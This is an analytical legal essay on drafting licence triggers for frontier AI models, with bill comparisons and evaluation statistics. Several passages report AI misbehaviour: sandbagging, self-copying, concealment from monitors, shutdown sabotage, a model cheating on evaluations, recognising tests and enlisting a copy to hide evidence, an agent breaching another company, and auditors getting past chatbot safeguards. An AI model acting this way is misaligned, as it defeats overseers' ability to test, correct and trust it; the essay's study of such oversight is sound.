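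An agreement is the quickest option and the least likely to end in court, since a developer that has consented has little reason to sue. When Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June, he wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the US government on protocols and standards and releases". HSF Kramer inferred from the episode that companies may do better by cooperating than by suing, and Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks.

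But a commitment as vague as the one Lutnick described would be almost impossible to enforce. A detailed contract would be better, though it still would not make deployment unlawful. If the developer of Model M broke its contract, the government could claim damages or withhold whatever it had promised in return, such as purchases or access to government computers. A judge might also order the developer to keep a specific promise, such as switching the model off after a failed test. Without such a promise, the developer could end the agreement and keep selling the model. And if officials had obtained the developer's consent by threatening an export order they had no power to issue, the developer could ask the court to disregard the agreement.

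## Writing conditions and triggers a court can apply

An agency with every statutory power it needs can still lose in court if its triggers are badly written. In the Model M example, it is unclear what "completes" means or when the 72 hours begin. The trigger also determines what the agency will later have to prove. An event that is easy to measure is easier to prove in court, but it may not be the danger that worried Congress.

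### Four kinds of trigger

For a capability trigger such as A, the agency has to prove that the model reached the stated score on the test named in the licence. It does not have to show that the model has hurt anyone or that the developer did anything wrong, so it can act before any harm occurs. A developer can evade the trigger by submitting a less capable version than the one its customers use, or by training the model to do badly on the test. The model may also score below its real ability without the developer intending it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, whether by the developer or the model.

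In court, the developer will attack the test, including its margin of error, and argue that a model's success in an exercise does not show that it is dangerous outside it. The agency can largely settle the second argument in advance by explaining in a regulation why success in the exercise indicates real danger. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the government had used published tables to decide whether there were jobs that a disability claimant could still do. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to prove again for each claimant that those jobs existed.

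A harm trigger, such as B, requires the agency to prove a loss of the stated size and connect it to the model. The connection is usually harder to prove. Judges are unlikely to think the agency is speculating, because the harm has already happened, but this also means the agency acts too late to prevent it. A developer can make the trigger harder to use by keeping few logs, and victims often hide breaches. The developer will also dispute the size of the loss. Forty thefts of $3 million each count as a $120 million loss only if the licence allows the agency to add them together. The FRONTIER Act avoids one such dispute by excluding falls in share value from its definition of property.

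A breach of a duty, as in trigger C, is the easiest trigger to prove. The agency needs the text of the duty and a record of what the developer did and when, which the developer's own emails will often provide. A court is more likely to question whether the breach matters than whether it happened. A report that arrives two hours late shows little about whether Model M is dangerous, so an agency would have trouble justifying revocation on that basis. Companies can also evade a reporting duty by not looking for incidents, or by reporting so many trivial ones that officials miss the serious ones.

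A trigger based on an official's judgment that a risk is unacceptable can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, and a developer can hardly train its model to get round it. The agency has to show that the official had evidence and reasoned from it to the conclusion. In 1980 the Supreme Court set aside a workplace limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, because the safety agency had cut the limit tenfold without first finding that the old level posed a significant risk. But judges do not demand proof of actual harm when Congress has written a statute that refers to danger. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld limits on lead in petrol under a statute about emissions that "will endanger" public health. It accepted that a lower probability is enough when the possible harm is worse.

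The developer will therefore focus on the words that describe the judgment. The FRONTIER Act allows a model to be suspended for an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". But the bill also defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm may be ten years away. A developer would reply that "imminent" must refer to the harm, and after *Loper Bright* the judge would choose between the two readings. Another provision is easier to defend because it gives the court something to check. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk, he must apply them in a technical assessment before making the finding, although he can issue a provisional order without an assessment.

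### Fair notice

The Constitution's guarantee of due process bars the government from punishing a company for breaking a rule it could not have understood beforehand. The leading case from a licensed industry is *FCC v. Fox* (2012). The Federal Communications Commission had long treated a single swear word as too fleeting to be indecent. It changed that policy in 2004, then applied the new one to awards shows that Fox had broadcast in 2002 and 2003. It also fined ABC stations about $1.24 million over seven seconds of nudity in a police drama broadcast in 2003.

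The Supreme Court set these decisions aside because the broadcasters had not received fair notice. The Commission pointed out that it had not fined Fox and had promised not to hold the broadcasts against the company when its licences came up for renewal. The Court found this insufficient because the Commission still had the legal power to count the broadcasts against Fox later, and its finding could damage Fox's reputation.

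An AI regulator will be tempted to do what the Commission did, because models will keep misbehaving in ways that nobody listed. Suppose Model M copies itself to another server and the developer doesn't report it. If the regulator has never said that self-copying is a "serious incident", it will struggle to revoke the developer's licence for failing to report it.

A court may cancel a penalty even if it accepts the regulator's reading of the rule. The Environmental Protection Agency fined General Electric $25,000 for distilling and reusing solvent contaminated with toxic transformer fluid, which the agency believed its rules forbade. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the appeals court in Washington accepted the agency's reading but cancelled the fine. It held that a company acting in good faith must be able to identify the standard with "ascertainable certainty". An agency can provide that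 certainty through guidance or a warning letter, so a regulator that notices an unclear trigger should write to its licence holders before enforcing it.

The agency would take a risk if it argued that withdrawing a licence for safety punishes nobody and so does not require fair notice. In *Satellite Broadcasting v. FCC* (1987), the same court applied the fair notice principle to a company that had lost only its chance of a licence, after it filed its applications at what the Commission considered the wrong office.

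Secrecy makes it harder to write capability triggers that a court can apply. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified benchmark, which may be tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but a developer that lost a licence over a benchmark it had never seen would have a strong complaint. But if the agency publishes all the tasks, developers can train their models on them. The agency could publish the skills it tests, the scoring rules, the threshold and some retired tasks, and withhold the live tasks until the test is over.

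### Whether the regulator must act

A trigger can oblige the regulator to act or merely permit it. The Delaney clause in US law on colour additives is a strict example of an obligation. It bars any dye found to cause cancer in people or animals. The Food and Drug Administration wanted to approve two such dyes because it estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in nine million for one and one in 19 billion for the other. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the appeals court in Washington refused to allow an exception for trivial risks because Congress had left the agency no choice.

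A mandatory trigger protects developers against favouritism, since officials cannot spare one company and punish another for the same test result. In court, the agency has to defend only its finding that the trigger was met. Outsiders can also enforce a mandatory trigger, because a judge can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), judges usually will not review an agency's decision not to use an optional power. The drawback of a mandatory trigger is that it leaves the agency no discretion. If trigger A were mandatory, the agency would have to revoke Model M's licence even if the developer had fixed the problem the next day.

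The permissive form seems better for suspending or revoking a licence, provided that the steps around the decision are mandatory. The statute could require the agency to decide within a set number of days of receiving evidence of a trigger, and to give reasons either way. The FRONTIER Act combines the two forms, so that the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order but "shall" rescind it once the developer meets the order's criteria.

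### The AI Kill Switch Act as a worked text

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". It would not create a licence, but a licensing statute would need much the same list of events, so the bill's wording is a useful test of whether a court could apply such triggers.

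The bill has not become law. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted it passed before that Congress ended in early January. Senator John Kennedy's separate bill stalled in September, when Senator Rand Paul objected to fast-tracking it. Paul called its mandate open-ended and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

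The coverage thresholds in Lieu's bill would exclude most such software. The developer must have used computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. The company running the system must offer it to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

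A developer's lawyers would quickly find gaps in the bill. A model launched in March earned nothing in the previous calendar year, so the bill would not cover it if "such technology" means that particular model. The agency would answer that the phrase covers the company's AI systems generally. A developer that only publishes weights for download may not be providing a hosted service or anything similar. The bill also does not specify which date's cloud prices count for the price test. If those prices fall by a quarter, training that once cost $120 million comes to $90 million.

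The bill defines a covered incident as any of these events, if it happens outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
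- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the damage trigger sets a minimum level of harm, and it is unclear whether officials may add up separate events to reach it. The loss-of-control trigger is the most vulnerable to a fair notice challenge. A coding assistant that rewrites a failing test so that it passes is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, and on a literal reading that would be enough for an emergency order. To use the concealment trigger, the agency might have to prove that a model had an "intention", a point on which experts disagree. The sabotage trigger does not specify who must carry out the sabotage, so a human hacker who blocked a shutdown instruction would also set it off.

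Because of the testing exemption, the bill may also fail to cover the incident that made it topical. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The agency could argue that the agent left the test when it reached another company's computers. That is a fair reading of "outside", but it does not satisfy the requirement that the company offer the system to others. The sponsor's posted text is dated 13 July, before the disclosure, which may explain the gap. A licence should end any testing exemption as soon as a model affects computers outside the test.

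Officials writing rules under the bill would have to consider a graduated response. They could require companies to be able to slow a system, disable one capability, move users to an earlier version, suspend the system or shut it down. An emergency order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government would not get direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, which would later help both sides prove what happened.

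The graduated response in this scheme is meant for a "credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". A Secretary who saw strong warning signs would have to wait to issue one, unless the signs already amounted to concealment or loss of control.

A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company may also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons, although he must report his determination to Congress. The lack of written reasons could hurt the government too, because under *Chenery* a court will uphold the order only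 on the reasons the Secretary gave at the time. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to describe the dangerous acts or circumstances "with reasonable particularity" and state what would end the order.

Breaches of the bill's ordinary duties could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Whether such fines also need a jury is a separate question. A trivial breach or "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days. That clause could undermine the bill's duty to report an incident within 15 days, because a company that reported on day 25 could argue that the delay was a technical defect it had already corrected.

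### How the thresholds compare

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026). They followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Computing power worth over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 10²⁶ training operations |
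| Size of company | At least $500 million revenue from the technology | Over $50 million revenue; more duties above $500 million | More duties above $50 million revenue with $1 billion of AI spending, and again above $5 billion with $10 billion |
| Level of harm | 10 deaths or $100 million, already caused | Risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same risk, but from a single incident |
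| Power over the model | Restrict or shut down after an incident | None listed | Suspend or restrict for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Highest daily fine | $20 million | $1 million | $10 million |

The harm figures are not directly comparable, because the Kill Switch Act counts damage that has happened, while the other two texts count damage that could happen. A model that has caused no harm might therefore meet the $1 billion threshold but not the Act's $100 million one.

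The draft would have given officials fewer ways to act on such a finding. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, lists fines, injunctions and revocable licences for auditors, but no power to suspend a model. The draft also defined a reportable incident very broadly, including any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike state laws, the draft did not require actual harm. A developer could have had to report every user who got a model to bypass its safeguards. Obernolte and Trahan dropped the phrase about risk-mitigation failures from the FRONTIER Act.

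The number of operations used to train a model is easy to prove from the developer's own records, and a threshold based on it is hard to challenge as vague. But it measures only the size of the training run, and a smaller model trained on a larger model's answers might be nearly as dangerous as the larger one. The threshold is therefore more useful for deciding who needs a licence than as a ground for revocation.

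### Changing the conditions as models change

A licence that names today's tests will soon be out of date. To change a condition for every licence holder, the agency will normally need a new regulation, which means publishing a proposal and considering comments. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency can skip those steps if it only explains an existing rule, even when the new explanation reverses an old one.

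Agencies often present a new requirement as an interpretation of an existing rule. *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996) concerned an Indiana dealer in lions and tigers. A regulation required him to keep the animals in structurally sound enclosures, and an internal memo added that the surrounding fence must be at least eight feet high. His fence was six feet high. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that the department could not derive an eight-foot minimum from the word "sound" by interpretation, so it needed a new regulation. An AI regulator that used a memo to set the threshold for "dangerous cyber capability" at half of test runs would lose for the same reason.

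Agencies also normally cannot write a rule that automatically adopts future editions of an outside standard. Under the federal rules on incorporation by reference, a regulation adopts only the edition it names. If Model M's licence refers to a private laboratory's exercise and the laboratory makes the exercise easier, the old edition still applies until the agency adopts the new one.

An agency can change a single developer's licence by issuing an order to that developer, after whatever hearing the law requires, because the Administrative Procedure Act treats amending a licence as part of licensing. It can also change many licences at once through a general rule. In 1959 the Federal Aviation Agency made a rule that airline pilots must stop flying at 60. The pilots' union argued that each pilot was entitled to a hearing before losing the right to fly, but a federal appeals court disagreed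 in *Air Line Pilots Association v. Quesada* (1960) because the rule was general.

Congress can prevent much of this litigation by making every licence subject to later rules from the start, as section 187 of the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear licences. The AI bills are less thorough. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule every year, but has no similar power to update the list of incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft Great American AI Act would have started with annual recommendations on its definitions, due from January 2028.

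Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the coverage thresholds but never lower them. A change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations, which gives developers excellent notice. But if a new training method produced a dangerous model just below 10²⁶ operations, the regulator would need another Act of Congress to cover it. A licensing law would work better if the agency could raise or lower thresholds by regulation, with time for developers of existing models to adapt. In an emergency, an agency may issue a rule first and take comments later if it has good cause, though courts read that exception narrowly.

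### The free-speech objection

A developer could also claim that the licensing scheme violates the First Amendment. The claim is strongest for source code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish an encryption program online. A federal appeals court in California held in 1999 that the licence requirement was an unlawful restraint on speech, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a replacement. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

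That reasoning fits weights less well, because weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn what a developer thinks. Researchers study weights and publish what they find, but they are a small share of the people who download a model. No appellate court appears to have settled the question.

A model's outputs look more like speech, since many are text, but it is unclear whose speech they are. The developer shapes how the model behaves without choosing its words. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) arose from the suicide of a teenager who had used the company's chatbots. The Florida judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbots' words were speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, which may be the better claim for a developer with millions of customers.

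If the First Amendment protects any of the activity that a deployment licence covers, the licence begins to look like a prior restraint, a measure that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts are especially hostile to these. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a cinema operator who had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court held that under any such scheme, the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly.

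The Kill Switch Act would probably fail that test because the company, rather than the government, has to go to court, its system may stay off in the meantime, and the court has no deadline. The FRONTIER Act comes closer because the Secretary must justify a provisional order within 30 days if the developer asks for a hearing. But a developer usually could not challenge the order in court until the Secretary issued a final one.

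But the full *Freedman* safeguards may not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require them for rally permits because the permits did not depend on what the speakers would say, though officials still needed adequate standards to guide them. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), the Court accepted ordinary court procedures for an adult bookshop's licence, partly because the criteria were objective. Precise triggers therefore help the agency because, unlike a power to revoke a licence over "unacceptable risk", they give fair notice and weaken the free-speech claim.

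The government's main reply is that safety conditions regulate what a model does, regardless of the content of its output. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a court from closing a New York bookshop because prostitution was taking place inside, even though closure would also have stopped the sale of books. New York's highest court then refused the closure under the state constitution. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It treated the code as speech but held that the order was aimed at what the code did.

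Courts often review such rules under intermediate scrutiny. A rule must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden speech substantially more than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and used this standard. It still relied on the government's concern about data collection to uphold a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it.

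The reply is convincing for triggers A and B, because conduct such as breaking into a computer does not express a view. It is less convincing for a trigger based on what a model tells people, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, because the regulator would have to read the answer to decide whether it was forbidden. The government would then have to meet a stricter test. A trigger limited to detailed, non-public help with a weapon might still pass, but one that covered "harmful information" would almost certainly fail.

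### Rewriting the Model M licence

With these points in mind, the agency could redraft the three triggers as follows. It may suspend or revoke the licence if:

- (A) in a test under the 2026 edition of the agency's cyber protocol, the version of Model M that customers use completes every listed step of the exercise in at least 50 of 100 valid runs, with no human help after the opening instruction;
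- (B) Model M materially contributes to a single incident that causes at least 10 deaths, or at least $100 million in repair costs, stolen funds and lost income, whether or not the developer was at fault; or
- (C) the developer fails to report a listed incident within 72 hours after an employee with safety or security duties has reasonable grounds to believe that it happened.

In trigger A, the named edition gives the developer fair notice and prevents the test from changing without a new rule. The list of steps and the ban on human help settle the dispute about the hint. The protocol would define a "valid" run before testing starts, so a dispute about a leaked password would not first arise in court. Testing the version customers use stops the developer from submitting a safer one, but it does not stop sandbagging, so the licence also needs a condition that gives the agency's testers enough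 access to look for it.

Trigger B now uses the FRONTIER Act's phrase "materially contributes" because a model will rarely be the only cause of a disaster. The list of losses excludes falls in share prices. The trigger is limited to a single incident so that the agency can't add up years of unrelated frauds, but a regulation should treat one group's linked attacks as one incident, or the forty thefts would not be covered. The trigger also counts deaths, following the Kill Switch Act, because the old version would have ignored a fatal accident that caused little financial loss. The wording on fault prevents a careful developer from arguing that the trigger doesn't apply because it did nothing wrong.

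For trigger C, a regulation would list the incidents, which should include theft of the weights, serious injuries, and any unauthorised action by the model on an outside computer, even one that began in a test. The 72 hours now start when a responsible employee has reason to believe an incident has occurred, so managers cannot delay the deadline by refusing to read a warning. The developer could send a short first report on time and correct it later without committing a breach.

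The word "may" remains, but the agency would have to decide within 30 days of receiving evidence of a trigger and publish its reasons. It would also have to lift a suspension once the developer met the order's terms.

None of the three triggers covers a danger that nobody has thought of. A fourth trigger for "any other unacceptable risk" would cover it but bring back the vagueness that the other changes remove. The agency would be safer with a separate emergency power that requires written findings and expires after a few weeks.

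## Proving with technical tests that a trigger was met

To use trigger A, the agency has to show that Model M completed the cyber exercise in at least 50 of 100 valid runs. Judges usually accept a regulator's technical findings, so an agency with a good test starts in a strong position. But the developer's lawyers will look first at who ran the test, which software they used and how they treated cheating, because these can greatly change the same model's score.

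### Where the evidence can come from

An agency's own tests are usually its best evidence, because it chooses the protocol and can explain every step, but it needs skilled staff to run them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In early November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer could use this to argue that the agency lacked the expertise that courts defer to, or that politics had influenced the result.

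An agency can also test the public product without the developer's help. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok this way in spring 2026. In less than 12 hours of testing, its investigators got past each chatbot's safeguards and obtained information useful for planning an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests included too few trials for statistical significance. OpenAI complained that the auditors had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from their own, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. Under trigger A, which forbids human help after the opening instruction, that complaint could invalidate a run.

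Developers have the fullest access to their models and know best how to get good results from them, but they also have the most to lose from a bad score. A finding that a developer publishes against its own interest is therefore useful evidence for the agency. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cyber risk. One way to reach that level is to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI would find it hard to call such a concern baseless in court. But at a formal hearing the agency must prove that the trigger was more likely than not met, and "cannot rule out" is a weaker claim.

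Outside evaluators are more independent, though they depend on developers for access. METR (2026), a research non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its broad launch. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A licence could avoid this problem by requiring developers to let evaluators report everything to the agency.

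Incident logs record what a model did outside a test, so the developer cannot object that the setting was artificial, but the developer controls the logs. After the GAO's tests, two companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a mistake. A licence condition requiring the developer to preserve its logs would be an easy way for the agency to guard against losing evidence.

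### What ten runs can prove

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model had to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model did so in 6 of 10.

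The original trigger A required success in "at least half of test runs". On a literal reading, the second result meets the trigger and the first does not. But if the trigger refers to the model's true success rate, meaning the share of runs it would complete if the test were repeated indefinitely, ten runs are weak evidence. A model with a true rate of 45 per cent would complete six or more runs out of ten about a quarter of the time.

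An exact 95 per cent confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. For six successes in ten, the interval runs from about 26 to about 88 per cent. A model with a true success rate at the lower limit would succeed six or more times in ten only 2.5 per cent of the time, and one at the upper limit would succeed six or fewer times only 2.5 per cent of the time. The table applies the same calculation to AISI's other results, including two from December 2026 on a harder network called Zero Energy.

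| Model | Exercise | Runs completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The two Mythos Preview results neither prove nor rule out a true success rate of at least half. With ten runs, a model has to succeed nine times before the lower limit passes 50 per cent. If it succeeds in only 60 per cent of runs, the agency needs about 110 runs, with 66 successes. A model whose true rate is 60 per cent would reach 66 successes only about half the time, so an agency that wanted a four-in-five chance of proving a rate of at least half would need roughly 200 runs.

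Two hundred runs need not cost much. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, they would cost about $34,000, and testers can do many runs at once. A court may well ask why an agency did only ten runs before moving to close down a major product.

A very capable model needs far fewer runs. Mathur gives the counts of 11 and 12 in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and adds that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. If the developer had that run counted as a success, the case would not change, and counting it as a failure would still leave the lower limit at about 62 per cent.

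Under *Steadman*, "more likely than not" is enough, so the law does not require 95 per cent confidence. Suppose that before the test every true success rate from zero to 100 per cent was equally likely. After six successes in ten, there is about a 73 per cent chance that the true rate is above half, which would satisfy that standard. After three in ten, the chance is about 11 per cent. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court also refused to treat statistical significance as essential. Investors in that case had sued a company for not disclosing reports that its cold remedy destroyed users' sense of smell. But a case based on six successes in ten is fragile, because if one of the six turns out to be a failure, the chance that the true rate is above half falls to 50 per cent and the agency has not proved its case.

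The redrafted trigger avoids most of this argument because it depends on a count, 50 successes in 100 runs, which the agency can prove from its logs. The developer will then attack the regulation that set the number. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would set off the trigger by chance about 18 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 55 per cent would fail to set it off about 13 per cent of the time. To prove a rate above half with 95 per cent confidence from the count alone, the agency would have to require 61 successes. It could reasonably choose 50 because missing a dangerous model is worse than suspending a slightly less capable one, but it should give that reason when it makes the rule.

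All these calculations cover only chance variation between runs of a single exercise. They can't show how the model would do on a different network, and neither could more runs of the same exercise. AISI's separate set of shorter cyber tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI acknowledges that a larger set could raise or lower its estimates.

### Why the same model gets different scores

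METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- about 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours;
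- 71 hours if it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours; and
- more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If Model M's licence had a trigger set at 24 hours, whether the developer kept the licence would depend on how the agency scored cheating. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for most software work, since the model has not done what it was told. For a cyber trigger, counting it as success is at least as reasonable, because an attacker doesn't care how the model got the secret. A court would probably accept either rule if the agency adopted it before testing. If the agency chose after seeing the scores, the developer would accuse it of picking the rule that gave the result it wanted.

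The software that connects a model to a test, often called a harness, can matter just as much. In ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives the model's best score as 62.7 per cent on a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9 per cent on a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. At the low reasoning-effort setting, it scored 17.5 per cent on the standard harness and 98 per cent on the other.

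OpenAI had already shown the effect with an older model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Yet many accounts of Astra's launch compared its 99.9 per cent with a 7.8 per cent score for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. An agency that made the same comparison in a revocation order would give the developer an easy argument against the order.

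ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. A licensing agency instead needs to know what someone could do with Model M, so it should normally test the model with the best harness available to customers. It also has to set the threshold for that harness, because a model that scores 50 per cent with a weak harness may be much more capable than one that scores 50 per cent with a strong one.

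Weak elicitation, a failure to draw out what a model can do, has the same effect as a weak harness. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and used simple software to keep results comparable over time. It acknowledges that this setup understates what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and the sixth every time without it. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached a limit of 100 million tokens.

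Weak elicitation mostly hurts the agency before it acts, because a dangerous model may never meet the trigger. If Model M meets the trigger despite a small budget and poor software, the developer has little basis to object in court that a better test would have produced a higher score.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such incidents, but warned that a future model with a cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers could not determine whether it had without deep access to the developer's internal systems. An agency that finds a low score suspicious therefore needs further evidence, such as logs of the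 model doing the same work well when it had no reason to think it was being tested.

Developers also keep changing models after testers have finished. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs and the later version completed 6, but if both were equally good, luck could produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, and this is stronger evidence of a real improvement. After the GAO's tests, Google objected that the auditors had used earlier models. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, though nobody independently checked this. Trigger A concerns "the version of Model M that customers use", so if the developer replaces that version during the investigation, the agency should test the new one before it decides.

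The same phrase would exclude some of the most alarming results. AISI tested the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. If Model M had produced those results, its 12 successes out of 12 would not meet trigger A. An agency worried about stolen weights, or about users bypassing the safeguards as the GAO's investigators did, needs a separate trigger for the model with its safeguards off.

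### When courts accept an agency's test

The leading case on deference to scientific judgment, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), came from reactor licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would not leak into the environment. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, reasoning that courts must generally be at their most deferential when reviewing an agency's predictions "at the frontiers of science". It helped that the Commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainty in its assumption.

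*Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) deals with experts who disagree. Opponents of a dam in Oregon cited new documents suggesting that the dam would do more damage to fishing than the Army Corps of Engineers had predicted. The Corps studied the documents, disputed their accuracy and importance, and decided that it did not need another environmental report. The Supreme Court held that an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts even if a judge would find the other side more persuasive, but that judges must still check carefully whether the agency really considered the new information.

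The Supreme Court repeated the principle from *Baltimore Gas* in *Seven County*, the 2025 railway case. For Model M, that principle would protect the agency's choice of exercise and its view that success in the exercise indicates real danger. It would give less protection to the agency's count of completed runs, because the Court in *Baltimore Gas* contrasted scientific predictions with "simple findings of fact", and whether a run reached the last step is closer to a finding of fact.

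Agencies sometimes lose these cases, usually because the test did not fit the facts or they did not disclose their method. In *Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998), the Environmental Protection Agency used a laboratory test to predict what would leak from treated smelter waste in a landfill. Measurements at the landfill showed much more arsenic and fluoride than the test predicted. The agency knew this and kept using the test, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held was arbitrary.

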